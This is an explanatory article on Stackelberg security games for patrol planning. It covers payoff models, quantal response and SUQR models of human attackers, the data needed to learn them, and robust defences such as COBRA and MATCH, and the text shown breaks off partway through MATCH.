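# Modelling human attackers in security games, and what happens when the attackers adapt

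## What is a security game?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, patrols or decoys to protect everything, and an attacker, who watches the defence and then chooses where to strike. The model comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have built security games for airport police, air marshals, coast guards and park rangers. Solving the game gives a probability of protecting each place, and a planner uses these probabilities to draw up the daily schedule. How well they work depends on how accurately the defender predicts what the attacker will do.

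### Randomised protection

The *targets* are the places open to attack, such as terminals, flights or stretches of forest. The defender has a limited number of *resources*, such as guards or dog teams, and must decide where to send them.

A fixed schedule fails because attackers can learn it. If a guard always stands at the main gate, anybody who watches for a week learns to use the side gate. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010), in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*, discuss several remedies that fall short. Treating all targets alike wastes guards on places that few attackers want. Weighting each target by its value is better, but an attacker who knows the weights can still choose the target that is most exposed. A schedule based on past attacks leaves the defender reacting to an intelligent opponent's earlier moves. People are also poor at being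 random, so schedules drawn up by hand tend to fall into patterns.

In a security game, the planner works out which target would look best to the attacker under each way of spreading the protection, then picks the spread that leaves the defender best off once the attacker has chosen. A single deployment, such as "guard at terminal 3 today", is a *pure strategy*. A rule that picks among deployments at random with fixed probabilities is a *mixed strategy*. An attacker considering a target cares about the chance of meeting a guard there, which is called the target's *coverage*. If the defender tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to protect targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, the coverages of targets 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1 and 1/2.

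If each guard can stand at any one target, the list of coverages completely describes the mixed strategy. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) note in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that a planner with *m* guards can turn any list of probabilities that adds up to no more than *m* into a random schedule. Air marshals are harder to schedule because they fly round trips, so a marshal who takes an outbound flight must also take a return flight.

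### Payoffs

Four numbers describe what is at stake at each target *i*. Two belong to the defender: a reward $r_i^d$ for stopping an attack there and a penalty $p_i^d$ for missing one. The other two are the attacker's: a reward $r_i^a$ for getting through and a penalty $p_i^a$ for running into a guard. With coverage $c_i$, the two sides' expected utilities from an attack on *i* are

$$u^d(c,i) = c_i\, r_i^d + (1-c_i)\, p_i^d$$

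$$u^a(c,i) = (1-c_i)\, r_i^a + c_i\, p_i^a$$

Jain and colleagues give an example target at which the defender gets 5 for stopping an attack and −20 for missing one, while the attacker gets −10 if stopped and 30 if not. If the defender covers the target with probability one half, the attacker's expected payoff is 10 and the defender's is −7.5. If the probability rises to three quarters, the attacker's expected payoff falls to 0 and the defender's rises to −1.25.

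The formulas simplify the game by making payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether a guard was there. The positions of the other guards don't matter, so the planner need not list every possible arrangement of guards, which keeps the arithmetic manageable. The only firm condition on the payoffs is that each player's reward at a target exceeds that player's penalty there, so more coverage of a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker at that target.

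In a *zero-sum* game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Most security games are not zero-sum. For example, a captured terrorist may still value the publicity, and an attacker who switches from a sensitive, heavily guarded target to an unguarded one of little importance may leave both sides better off.

### Why the defender goes first

In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and responds. The defender moves first because patrols run every day, and the attacker can watch them before choosing when to attack.

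Under the standard assumption, the attacker sees the exact coverage of each target but not the result of the day's draw. The attacker knows that the guard is at the main gate three days in four, but not whether today is one of them. The attacker's choice depends on nothing else about the defender, not even the defender's payoffs.

Announcing the probabilities need not put the leader at a disadvantage. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Announcing "rock" is a bad idea, but a player who announces that they will play each move a third of the time is no worse off. Outside zero-sum games, the announcement can help the leader. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showed that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as when both players move at once. Roughly, this is because the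 leader can always announce the mixed strategy it would have played anyway, and sometimes it can find a better one.

Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that some attackers will skip surveillance because of the effort it takes, especially where officers work undercover. This often leaves the defender's choice unchanged. They proved that the best strategy to announce is also an equilibrium strategy against an attacker who sees nothing, provided that a resource able to cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The Los Angeles airport checkpoints meet this condition, but air marshals do not naturally meet it because they must fly complete tours.

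### One guard, two targets

Gan and colleagues use an example small enough to solve by hand. One guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing from a failed attack. If the guard covers A with probability $c_A$ and B with probability $c_B$, an attack on A gives the defender an expected utility of $-(1-c_A)$ and the attacker $3(1-c_A)$, while an attack on B gives them $-(1-c_B)$ and $1-c_B$.

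Suppose the attacker always chooses a *best response*, the target with the highest expected payoff given the coverages. For each of the two targets, the defender can find the best coverage that makes that target a best response, and then choose the better of the two results. Leaving the guard idle never helps here, so $c_B = 1-c_A$.

- If the attack is to fall on A, then A must be worth at least as much to the attacker as B: $3(1-c_A) \ge c_A$, which means $c_A \le 3/4$. The defender wants as much coverage on A as this allows, so $c_A = 3/4$, and the result is −1/4.
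- If the attack is to fall on B, the inequality turns round and $c_A$ must be at least 3/4. That leaves at most 1/4 for B, and the defender can do no better than −3/4.

The defender therefore commits to 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B, the attacker goes for A, and the defender expects −1/4. This is the game's *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. In general notation it is a pair of coverage and target that solves

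$$\max_{c}\ \max_{i \in BR(c)} u^d(c,i),$$

where $BR(c)$ is the set of the attacker's best responses to *c*.

"Strong" refers to a convention for breaking ties. At these coverages, both targets are worth 3/4 to the attacker. The definition assumes the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, by attacking A. The defender would lose 3/4 from an attack on B, three times as much as from an attack on A. The usual justification is that the defender can break the tie by shifting coverage slightly. At coverages of 0.74 and 0.26, the attacker expects 0.78 from A and 0.74 from B, and the defender gives up only 0.01. This works as long as the attacker notices the difference of 0.04 and acts on it.

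The defender's entire gain from going first also comes from the tie. If both sides move at once, the defender's equilibrium coverages are still 3/4 and 1/4, but the attacker attacks A and B equally often and the defender's expected payoff is −1/2.

A defender who would rather not predict the attacker at all can choose the *maximin strategy*, the coverage whose worst outcome is as good as possible:

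$$\max_{c}\ \min_{i} u^d(c,i)$$

The defender values both targets equally, so the maximin strategy is to guard each one half the time, which gives the defender an expected payoff of −1/2 whichever target is attacked. This calculation doesn't use the attacker's payoffs. The maximin and strong Stackelberg equilibrium strategies are the same in a zero-sum game, and they would be the same here if the attacker valued A and B equally.

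| Coverage of A and B | Defender's result if A is the target | Defender's result if B is the target |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 and 1/4 (strong Stackelberg equilibrium) | −1/4 | −3/4 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 (maximin) | −1/2 | −1/2 |

A defender who acts on the belief that the attacker prefers A gains a quarter of a point if the belief is right, and loses a quarter of a point if the attack comes at B.

### Security games in use

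Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used the ARMOR system since August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and route bomb-sniffing dogs through its eight terminals. According to Jain and colleagues, officers at ARMOR-scheduled checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles by January 2009. This figure measures how much the system was used, not how many attacks it prevented. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a second system, IRIS, in October 2009. IRIS handles a much larger problem, with tens of thousands of flights a day.

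The US Coast Guard schedules port patrols with PROTECT. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* reports that the service judged the first deployment, in Boston, a success. By 2016, it was also using PROTECT in New York, Los Angeles and Houston, according to Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security*. PROTECT's designers replaced the perfectly rational attacker of earlier systems with *quantal response*, a model in which people choose better targets more often but do not always choose the best one.

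Wildlife protection came next. *Stackelberg Security Games*, a 2018 survey by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, lists PAWS, a patrol-planning assistant that researchers evaluated in Malaysia and in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. It also lists systems for fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro and for fisheries protection.

### When the prediction fails

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium rests on two assumptions about the attacker: the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, and the attacker never makes a mistake.

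Terrorists' payoffs cannot be obtained by asking them, so Jain and colleagues relied on estimates from security experts. In a test run for the air marshals, one week of flights would have needed 10,284 separate numbers. The designers reduced this to 114 by having officers score attributes of flights instead of the flights themselves. Experts may also be unsure whom they face, so the airport model allows for several *attacker types*. Each type is a full set of attacker payoffs with a probability attached, for example 20 per cent for a well-financed group and 80 per cent for an amateur. Someone still has to guess the types, their payoffs and their probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues call the assumption that both sides know each other's payoffs "at best an approximation of the truth".

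Perfect rationality is no easier to defend. Sinha and colleagues consider it unrealistic in wildlife protection and many similar settings, and Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, say the same of most realistic applications. This matters because small errors by the attacker tend to reduce the defender's payoff sharply at the equilibrium. The defender adds coverage to the favoured target until another target is just as attractive, then relies on the attacker not to choose the other one. Rahman and colleagues proved that an attacker who makes even slight random errors, of the quantal-response kind, divides attacks equally among tied targets. In the two-target game, the defender therefore gets −1/2 instead of the −1/4 predicted at equilibrium, which removes the whole advantage over the maximin strategy.

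Similar ties occur in other games. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) considered games in which both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. They proved that, with probability one, the leader's best commitment either involves no randomising or leaves the follower another equally good reply that hurts the leader. Security games have more regular payoff tables, so the theorem does not automatically cover all of them, but the ties it describes arise in the same way as the one in the example.

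Imperfect observation harms the defender similarly. Real attackers see a limited number of patrols and have to estimate the probabilities from them. Suppose the attacker watches the guard for ten days and takes the observed frequency as the truth. With a true coverage of 3/4 on A, there is a 53 per cent chance of seeing the guard there on eight or more days, which makes B look better. The defender's expected result is about −0.51, slightly worse than with no prediction. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) proved that mixed Stackelberg commitments outside zero-sum games are fragile in this way. They also showed that a leader who moves slightly away from the tie can come close to the Stackelberg payoff as the follower's observations accumulate.

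In all of these cases, the defender's prediction was *wrong from the start* because it used the wrong payoffs or the wrong account of how people choose. Even a tiny error can matter. If B is worth 1.1 to the attacker instead of 1, then at coverages of 3/4 on A and 1/4 on B, the attacker expects 0.825 from B and 0.75 from A, and the defender loses 3/4 where it expected to lose 1/4. Better models and more data are the natural remedy, provided the attacker stays the same while the defender learns.

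Attackers often change with experience, so a prediction that was accurate when the defender made it can later become wrong. An attacker who goes for A and runs into the guard may try B next time, even though the coverages and payoffs have not changed. Old data can then make predictions worse, because it describes how the attacker used to behave. Researchers call such an attacker adaptive. They also use the word for an attacker who has found out what the defence is and adjusts their choice of target to it.

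The remaining possibility is that the *attacker deliberately misleads* the defender. Many defenders learn payoffs by watching which targets people attack, which gives an attacker a reason to act as if its payoffs were different. In the two-target game, Gan and colleagues have the attacker behave throughout as though A were worth only 1. The defender concludes that both targets are equally attractive and moves to half coverage on each. This raises the attacker's expected payoff from attacking A from 3/4 to 3/2. More data of the same sort would not help the defender, because an attacker who keeps up the pretence makes exactly the same choices as an honest attacker with those payoffs.

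## How do defenders model human attackers?

An *opponent model* is a rule, usually fitted to past attacks, that gives each target a probability of attack. It replaces the assumption that the attacker always chooses a best response. Under the standard rules, attackers respond to coverage, so a defender who moves a guard can predict where the attacks will go instead. The rule itself does not change with the attackers' experience.

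Much of the evidence comes from an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", which Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues used in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013) to imitate the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Players see eight gates, know that guards stand behind three of them, and choose one to open. For each gate, the screen shows the probability of a guard, the reward for finding none and the penalty for finding one. The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earned a cent per point. One gate had a 0.59 probability of a guard, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3, so its expected value was 1.51 points.

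### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. They also judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Yang and colleagues turned this into a model of attackers by giving each target a "prospect" in place of its expected value:

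$$\text{prospect}(i) = \pi(c_i)\,V(p_i^a) + \pi(1-c_i)\,V(r_i^a)$$

$$\pi(x) = \frac{x^\gamma}{(x^\gamma + (1-x)^\gamma)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad V(z) = \begin{cases} z^\alpha & z \ge 0 \\ -\theta(-z)^\beta & z < 0 \end{cases}$$

The parameter γ controls how far people distort probabilities, with no distortion at γ = 1. When α and β are below 1, each further point of gain or loss matters less than the one before. θ is the extra weight on losses. Earlier laboratory work suggested values of 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for θ and 0.64 for γ. With these values, the gate with an expected value of 1.51 has a prospect of about −0.5, so it feels like a slightly bad bet even though it gains points on average.

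The attacker then picks the target with the highest prospect. To fit the parameters, Yang and colleagues tried 320,000 combinations and kept the one that most often predicted the gate players chose, using data from 80 players. The fitted theory still predicted the wrong gate for 71 per cent of choices outside the fitting data, compared with 67 per cent when they assumed perfect rationality. Both rules predict a single gate, so neither can do well when people facing the same screen spread their choices over several.

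### Quantal response

*Quantal response* (QR) makes the choice itself random. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey brought it into game theory in 1995 from the study of how people choose among separate options. An attacker who faces coverages *c* chooses target *i* with probability

$$q_i(c) = \frac{e^{\lambda u^a(c,i)}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u^a(c,j)}}$$

where $u^a(c,i)$ is the attacker's expected utility, as before. People make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and λ sets how much less often. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the behaviour approaches a best response. If one target is worth a point more than another, the attacker is $e^\lambda$ times as likely to choose it. The size of λ therefore depends on the units: a λ fitted to payoffs in cents means something different for payoffs in dollars.

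QR ranks the targets in the same order as expected value does. The gate it rates most likely is therefore always the one a perfectly rational attacker would choose, and in Yang and colleagues' data both models got the single gate wrong 67 per cent of the time. QR was better at predicting how attacks were spread across all eight gates. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of attacks and got about 0.22 for QR, 0.76 for perfect rationality and 0.81 for prospect theory. This comparison favours QR somewhat, since a model that puts all the probability on one gate can never closely match attacks that are spread out. But the defender does need to know the whole pattern, because even unlikely attacks can do a lot of harm. One gate in the experiment offered attackers a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10. Two of the defences tested gave it coverage of at most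 5 per cent, on the assumption that nobody would choose it. About 10 per cent of players did, and the defender lost 6 points whenever no guard was there.

### Fitting the model to attacks

In the two-target game from the previous section, if the guard spends half the time at each target, A is worth 1.5 to the attacker and B is worth 0.5. The difference is one point, so under QR the odds of an attack on A are $e^\lambda$ to 1. If 73 of 100 attacks fall on A, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, so λ is about 1.

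With more targets and more games, no single λ will reproduce every proportion. Researchers then choose the λ under which the observed attacks were most probable, the *maximum likelihood* estimate. If $N_i$ of the *N* attacks in a game fell on target *i*, the quantity to maximise is the logarithm of that probability:

$$\log L(\lambda) = \lambda \sum_i N_i\, u^a(c,i) - N \log \sum_j e^{\lambda u^a(c,j)}$$

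The derivative is zero when the average expected value of the targets people chose equals the average under the model. If people chose better targets than the model predicts, λ has to rise. The function is concave, so a program that keeps adjusting λ to increase the function's value will find the best λ and not get stuck at a lower peak.

Yang and colleagues fitted λ to the choices of 80 players, who each played 35 games, and got 0.55. Data from an earlier experiment had given 0.76. Rewards and penalties in these games ran up to 10 points, and one extra point of expected value made players 1.7 times as likely to choose a gate by the first estimate and 2.1 times as likely by the second. Each estimate describes the players as a group, so it could come from people who all make small errors or from a mixture of careful players and players who click at random.

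### Dropping expected value

The players who opened the almost unguarded gate with a reward of 1 seem to have been drawn to the low coverage itself. Yang and colleagues added a bonus to QR for whichever gate had the least coverage. The fitted bonus roughly doubled that gate's odds of being chosen.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, went further. They kept the random choice but replaced expected value with a weighted sum of the numbers on the screen. The result is *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR):

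$$q_i(c) = \frac{e^{w_1 c_i + w_2 r_i^a + w_3 p_i^a}}{\sum_j e^{w_1 c_j + w_2 r_j^a + w_3 p_j^a}}$$

The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ apply to coverage, reward and penalty respectively. Penalties are negative numbers, so a positive $w_3$ means that harsher penalties deter attackers. The formula needs no separate λ because λ would only rescale all three weights. The weights can be fitted by maximum likelihood, as in QR, and the likelihood function again has no local maxima that aren't global.

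Nguyen and colleagues fitted the weights to 33 people playing 10 games and got −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty. With these weights, ten extra percentage points of coverage cut a gate's odds of being attacked to 37 per cent of their previous value, while an extra point of reward raises them by 45 per cent. About 2.7 extra points of reward would offset the added coverage.

SUQR and QR can differ on which gate people prefer. The gate with coverage 0.59, reward 8 and penalty −3 has an expected value of 1.51, while an imaginary gate with coverage 0.30, reward 3 and penalty −5 has an expected value of 0.60. QR with λ = 0.76 therefore makes the higher-reward gate twice as likely to be chosen as the other. The SUQR scores are about −3.30 for the first gate and −2.60 for the second, which makes the less-covered gate twice as likely.

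Nguyen and colleagues tested both models on 100 further payoff structures, each a full table of rewards and penalties for the eight gates. For each structure, they used a chi-squared test to check whether players' choices differed significantly from the model's prediction. SUQR's predictions fitted in 51 per cent of cases and QR's in 8 per cent. A perfectly correct model would pass about 95 per cent of the time at the threshold they used, so SUQR was much better than QR but still wrong in many games. Some of SUQR's advantage may come from the set-up, because its weights came from the same earlier experiment as the test games, while QR's λ of 0.76 came from a different one.

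A sum predicts better than expected value, which is strange because adding a probability to a reward makes no sense as a way of valuing a gamble. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people rely on simple heuristics. Looking for a gate with low coverage and a decent reward is easier than working out eight expected values, which takes sixteen multiplications. They also cite older psychological research in which simple sums of a few features predicted well, while complicated formulas overfitted by matching accidents in the data. Their own results fit that pattern, since a version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's reward and penalty, fitted only 44 per cent of the test games.

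Another, more mechanical reason is that QR has only one adjustable number, which raises or lowers the randomness of all choices together. Unlike SUQR, which has three weights, it can't represent people paying too much attention to guards and too little to penalties. But this flexibility can give SUQR unreasonable results in extreme cases. For example, a penalty of −10 lowers a gate's SUQR score even if the gate has zero coverage and nobody could incur the penalty. SUQR summarizes how people chose in games like those in its data, so a defender should be careful about using it in very different games.

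*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, by Abbasi, Short and colleagues, compared ten models in a different game. Players travelled between six metro stations collecting stars while two officers patrolled. The players could see what share of the time the officers spent at each station. If they met an officer, they got no stars at that station but faced no other penalty. SUQR again predicted much better than QR. Versions that also distorted the probabilities did better still, though the distortion ran in the opposite direction to prospect theory's. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes later experiments in which the fitted weight on coverage was positive, as if guards attracted attackers, although the players were choosing targets with moderate or low coverage. A later model called SHARP deals with this by using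 an S-shaped probability curve, which is also the reverse of prospect theory's.

### When choices are not independent

QR and SUQR both assume that the odds of an attacker choosing one target over another depend only on those two targets. Economists call this assumption the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and it can lead to strange predictions when some targets are similar.

Suppose a forest has two equally attractive poaching sites, one in the north and one in the south, so each draws half the attacks. If an equally attractive third site opens beside the southern one, QR predicts a third of the attacks at each site, which raises the south's share from a half to two thirds. But a poacher who first chooses between north and south, and only later decides where to set snares, may still go north about half the time. The same problem arises if the forest stays the same and a planner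 divides the south into smaller cells on the map.

Mai and Sinha (2022), in *Choices Are Not Independent*, brought in a model from transport and consumer research to handle this. They sort the targets into groups called nests. The attacker picks a nest and then a target inside it, so target *i* in nest *n* has probability

$$q_i = \frac{W_n^{\sigma_n}}{\sum_m W_m^{\sigma_m}} \cdot \frac{e^{\lambda u^a(c,i)}}{W_n}, \qquad W_n = \sum_{j \in n} e^{\lambda u^a(c,j)}$$

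The second fraction is ordinary QR within the nest. $W_n$ measures the nest's overall attractiveness, and $\sigma_n$, between 0 and 1, sets how much that attractiveness counts when the attacker chooses between nests. The formula reduces to QR if every $\sigma_n$ is 1, while if they are all 0, the attacker picks a nest without regard to what is in it. In the forest, with $\sigma$ at one half for both areas, the south's share rises to 59 per cent.

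Mai and Sinha tested the model only on simulated attackers who followed the nested rule. A defence that ignored the nests did significantly worse, which was inevitable with attackers simulated this way. The simulations estimate how much worse a defender would do by ignoring the nests if poachers choose this way, but they don't test whether poachers do. Studies of travellers and shoppers have often found that nested models fit better than plain ones, which is a reason to test the model on people.

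### Computing a defence

Once the defender has a model, the task is to choose coverages that maximise the average result over all the attacks it predicts:

$$\max_c \sum_i q_i(c)\, u^d(c,i)$$

In the two-target game with λ = 1, if the guard covers A with probability $c_A$ and B the rest of the time, a share $1/(1+e^{4c_A-3})$ of the attacks falls on A. As before, half coverage and the equilibrium coverage of 3/4 both give the defender −1/2. The defender does best by covering A with probability of about 0.63. At that coverage, A is worth 1.11 to the attacker and B is worth 0.63, so 62 per cent of attacks go to A, where the guard is more likely to be. The defender's expected payoff is $-(0.62 \times 0.37 + 0.38 \times 0.63)$, or about −0.47.

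| λ | Best coverage of A | Share of attacks on A | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random attacker) | any | 50% | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 62% | −0.47 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 94% | −0.34 |
| approaching infinity | approaches 0.75 | approaches 100% | approaches −0.25 |

The defender gains little at λ = 1 because it has little influence over which target the attacker chooses. As the attacker more reliably picks the better target, the defender can make the two targets more nearly equal in value to the attacker and still expect most attacks on A. Overestimating the attacker's errors does little harm in this game. If a defender plans for λ = 1 and meets a perfectly rational attacker, every attack goes to A and the defender gets −0.37.

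Greater attacker rationality can hurt or help the defender. In the computer-network games that Rahman and colleagues studied, the defender's best achievable result was high against nearly random attackers, who waste their attacks. As the rationality parameter λ increased, that result fell to its lowest point near λ = 0.5, then rose towards the equilibrium value.

With hundreds of targets, the defender needs a computer to search for the best plan. The problem is *non-convex*, so a plan that small changes can't improve may still not be the best overall. Extra coverage at one target lowers the loss there but shifts attacks to other targets, and the exponential terms make the size of that shift depend on the plan. A defender might steer attackers towards one target where an attack does little damage or towards another, and each plan can look better than any similar plan.

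Yang and colleagues dealt with this by running a local search from 300 random starting points and keeping the best result. This method usually finds the best solution but isn't guaranteed to. Rahman and colleagues used 50 starts on their games. Nearly all of them reached the same answer, though occasionally a run stopped a few hundredths of a point short.

For plain QR there is a better method, which Mai and Sinha describe as a known result. Instead of asking for the best plan, the program asks whether any plan gives the defender at least some value *v*. Multiplying out the denominator of the QR formula turns this into

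$$\sum_i e^{\lambda u^a(c,i)}\,\bigl(u^d(c,i) - v\bigr) \ge 0$$

Each term now involves the coverage of only one target. Changing the variable from $c_i$ to $e^{-\lambda(r_i^a - p_i^a)c_i}$ makes the question convex, and the program can repeat it with higher or lower values of *v* until it gets close to the best one. Nests break this separation because the targets in a nest affect each other. Mai and Sinha therefore divided the guards among the nests, solved each nest approximately and combined the answers. With eight processor cores, they solved games with 400 targets in about 40 minutes. For prospect theory, Yang and colleagues replaced the curve π with five straight segments so that standard software for problems with yes-or-no variables could find the plan.

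### How much data does a defender need?

Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, asked how many attacks a defender must record before the fitted model is probably close to the best model of its kind. They used *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, a standard machine learning framework. The defender chooses a tolerable error α and a tolerable chance of failure δ, and the theory gives a number of observations sufficient to meet both.

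Their main result concerns a generalised SUQR, in which each target has its own fixed attractiveness instead of one computed from its reward and penalty. With *T* targets, the number of attacks needed grows as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + T\log\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)$$

Doubling the number of targets slightly more than doubles the data needed, and halving the error takes at least four times as much data. Standard SUQR needs far less because all the targets share the same three weights. Sinha and colleagues also analysed a much more flexible model, which assumes only that attack probabilities vary smoothly with coverage. The data it needs grows roughly like *T* to the power *T*, so the guarantee is useless for more than a few targets.

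Guarantees of this kind tend to be pessimistic. On records of 655 poaching attacks in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2012, the freer model predicted the number of attacks in each square kilometre better than either version of SUQR, but SUQR did better on a smaller set of Mechanical Turk data. More data helped, but slowly. When Sinha and colleagues predicted only whether poachers would attack a given cell, SUQR's error (measured on a logarithmic scale, near the worst of 100 trial runs) fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the attacks to 1.80 with all of them. They estimated that lowering it to 1.64 would take two more years of records.

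A model that predicts past attacks well may still lead to a bad defence, as the two-target game shows. Suppose the guard has always spent half the time at each target, and 73 per cent of attacks have fallen on A. QR with λ = 1 fits this data, but so does a model in which attackers ignore coverage and prefer A. A defender who adopts the second model will put the guard on A permanently and expect a payoff of −0.27. If the attackers really follow QR, 73 per cent of them will attack B, and the defender will get −0.73. More data collected at half coverage would not reveal the error, because both models predict the same attacks there.

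Sinha and colleagues' guarantee for the defender's payoff therefore holds only if the records also include coverages close to the best plan and to the plan the defender ends up choosing. Since nobody knows the best plan in advance, they recommend collecting attacks against many different defences rather than many attacks against a few. In *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) instead train the model to produce a good defence, since the most accurate model overall may be inaccurate where the defender's decision depends on it.

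Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, proved that three different defences can be enough. They assume that an attacker's utility for each target is a straight-line function of its coverage, $u_t(c_t) = w_t c_t + k_t$, and that the attacker chooses by the QR formula. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\ln\frac{q_t}{q_n} = u_t(c_t) - u_n(c_n)$$

The defender can estimate the left side by counting attacks. With *n* targets there are 2*n* unknown numbers, but one can be set arbitrarily because adding the same amount to every utility does not change the equations. That leaves 2*n* − 1 unknowns. Each defence supplies *n* − 1 equations, so two defences give 2*n* − 2, which is one too few, and a third supplies enough.

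The number of attacks to record under each of the three defences is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon\nu\kappa}\right)^2 \log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

where ε is the permitted error in the utilities, ρ is the smallest probability of attack on any target, and ν and κ measure how much the three defences differ. If the defences are nearly the same, small counting errors produce large errors in the answer. When the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and ε is at most 1/4, the plan computed from the estimates falls short of the best possible one by at most 8ε.

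The theorem works because attackers make mistakes. A perfectly rational attacker reveals only which target is best, so a defender has to try many plans, some of them very bad, to see when that choice changes. A quantal attacker hits each target some of the time, so the defender can infer from the frequencies how attractive each one is. In *Learning Attacker Utilities in Nested-Logit Security Games*, Ling and Oh extended the method to attackers who choose by nests (groups of similar targets), with a similar rate of learning.

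In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, Haghtalab and colleagues needed more than 2,000 attacks under each defence to reduce the error in the attack probabilities to about 0.02. They also tried the method on human choices from two earlier experiments, with only 30 to 50 attacks per game. Learning from the three most different defences gave better predictions than learning from the three most similar in 19 of 22 payoff structures in one experiment and 7 of 8 in the other. This supports the advice to learn from varied defences, but the samples were too small to test the theorem's accuracy guarantee.

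Field data departs further from the theorem's assumptions. The Ugandan records contain 655 attacks spread over 2,423 map cells, so most cells had none, while the theorem needs a reasonable number at every target. Haghtalab and colleagues count each snare as an attack and note that rangers in some areas find more than a thousand a year, but a poacher who sets twenty snares in one valley has arguably made one decision. Rangers record the patrols they walked, so an analyst must guess the probabilities behind them, for example by treating a whole winter's patrols as draws from one mixed strategy.

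The most demanding assumption is that the attackers' response rule stays fixed. Haghtalab and colleagues state that their attacker is non-adaptive, and Sinha and colleagues treat all their observations as draws from one unchanging distribution. The assumption allows attackers to move to B when A gets more guards, since the rule covers that, but it rules out their learning from being caught, passing on advice or being replaced by people with different habits. At the Ugandan rate of 655 recorded attacks a year, collecting 2,000 attacks under each of three defences would take about nine years, and poachers would have to keep choosing targets in the same way throughout.

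## Do attacker models beat defences that make no prediction?

A defender who can't wait nine years for data can still use *robust optimisation* to prepare for attackers' mistakes without predicting how often each one will happen. The defender decides which outcomes are possible, ignores how likely they are, and picks the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. The maximin strategy is the extreme version because it treats an attack on any target as possible, even when the defender knows a lot about what attackers want. Researchers at the University of Southern California therefore looked for defences between maximin and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

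### COBRA and MATCH

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, assumed that people will settle for any target that is nearly as good as the best. Their algorithm, COBRA, draws a line ε points below the attacker's best expected payoff. It then looks for the coverages with the best worst case among the targets above the line:

$$\max_c\ \min_{i:\ u^a(c,i)\, >\, \max_j u^a(c,j)-\varepsilon} u^d(c,i)$$

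If ε is 0.5 in the two-target game, COBRA covers A with probability 0.625. A is then worth 1.125 to the attacker and B is worth 0.625, so B is just outside the set of near-best targets. The defender's expected payoff is −0.375. As ε shrinks towards zero, the plan approaches the equilibrium. A large enough ε makes every target near-best and gives the maximin strategy.

COBRA also allows for attackers who have seen little of the defence. Psychologists have found that people with no information about a set of events treat them all as equally likely, and are slow to abandon that assumption as evidence comes in. COBRA represents this *anchoring bias* as a weighted average of the true probabilities and equal ones, with weight α on the equal ones. With three guards and eight doors, equal probabilities give each door a coverage of 3/8. If α is one half, an attacker perceives a true coverage of 0.6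 as about 0.49.

COBRA's weakness is its sharp cutoff. A target slightly below the cutoff gets no protection for its own sake, however damaging an attack there would be. This is why COBRA was one of the two defences that left the gate with a reward of 1 and a penalty of −10 almost unguarded.

In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, replaced the line with a sliding limit. Their algorithm, MATCH, allows a mistake by the attacker to cost the defender at most β times what it costs the attacker. Let *q* be the attacker's best response. MATCH looks for the coverages that give the defender the highest value γ under two conditions:

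$$\gamma \le u^d(c,q)$$

$$\gamma - u^d(c,i) \le \beta\,\bigl(u^a(c,q) - u^a(c,i)\bigr)\quad \text{for every target } i \text{ with } c_i < 1$$

The first condition keeps γ no higher than the defender's payoff from an attack on *q*. In the second, the left side is the defender's loss if the attacker chooses *i* instead, and the bracket on the right is the attacker's loss from that choice. The less the attacker loses by a mistake, therefore, the less that mistake can harm the defender.

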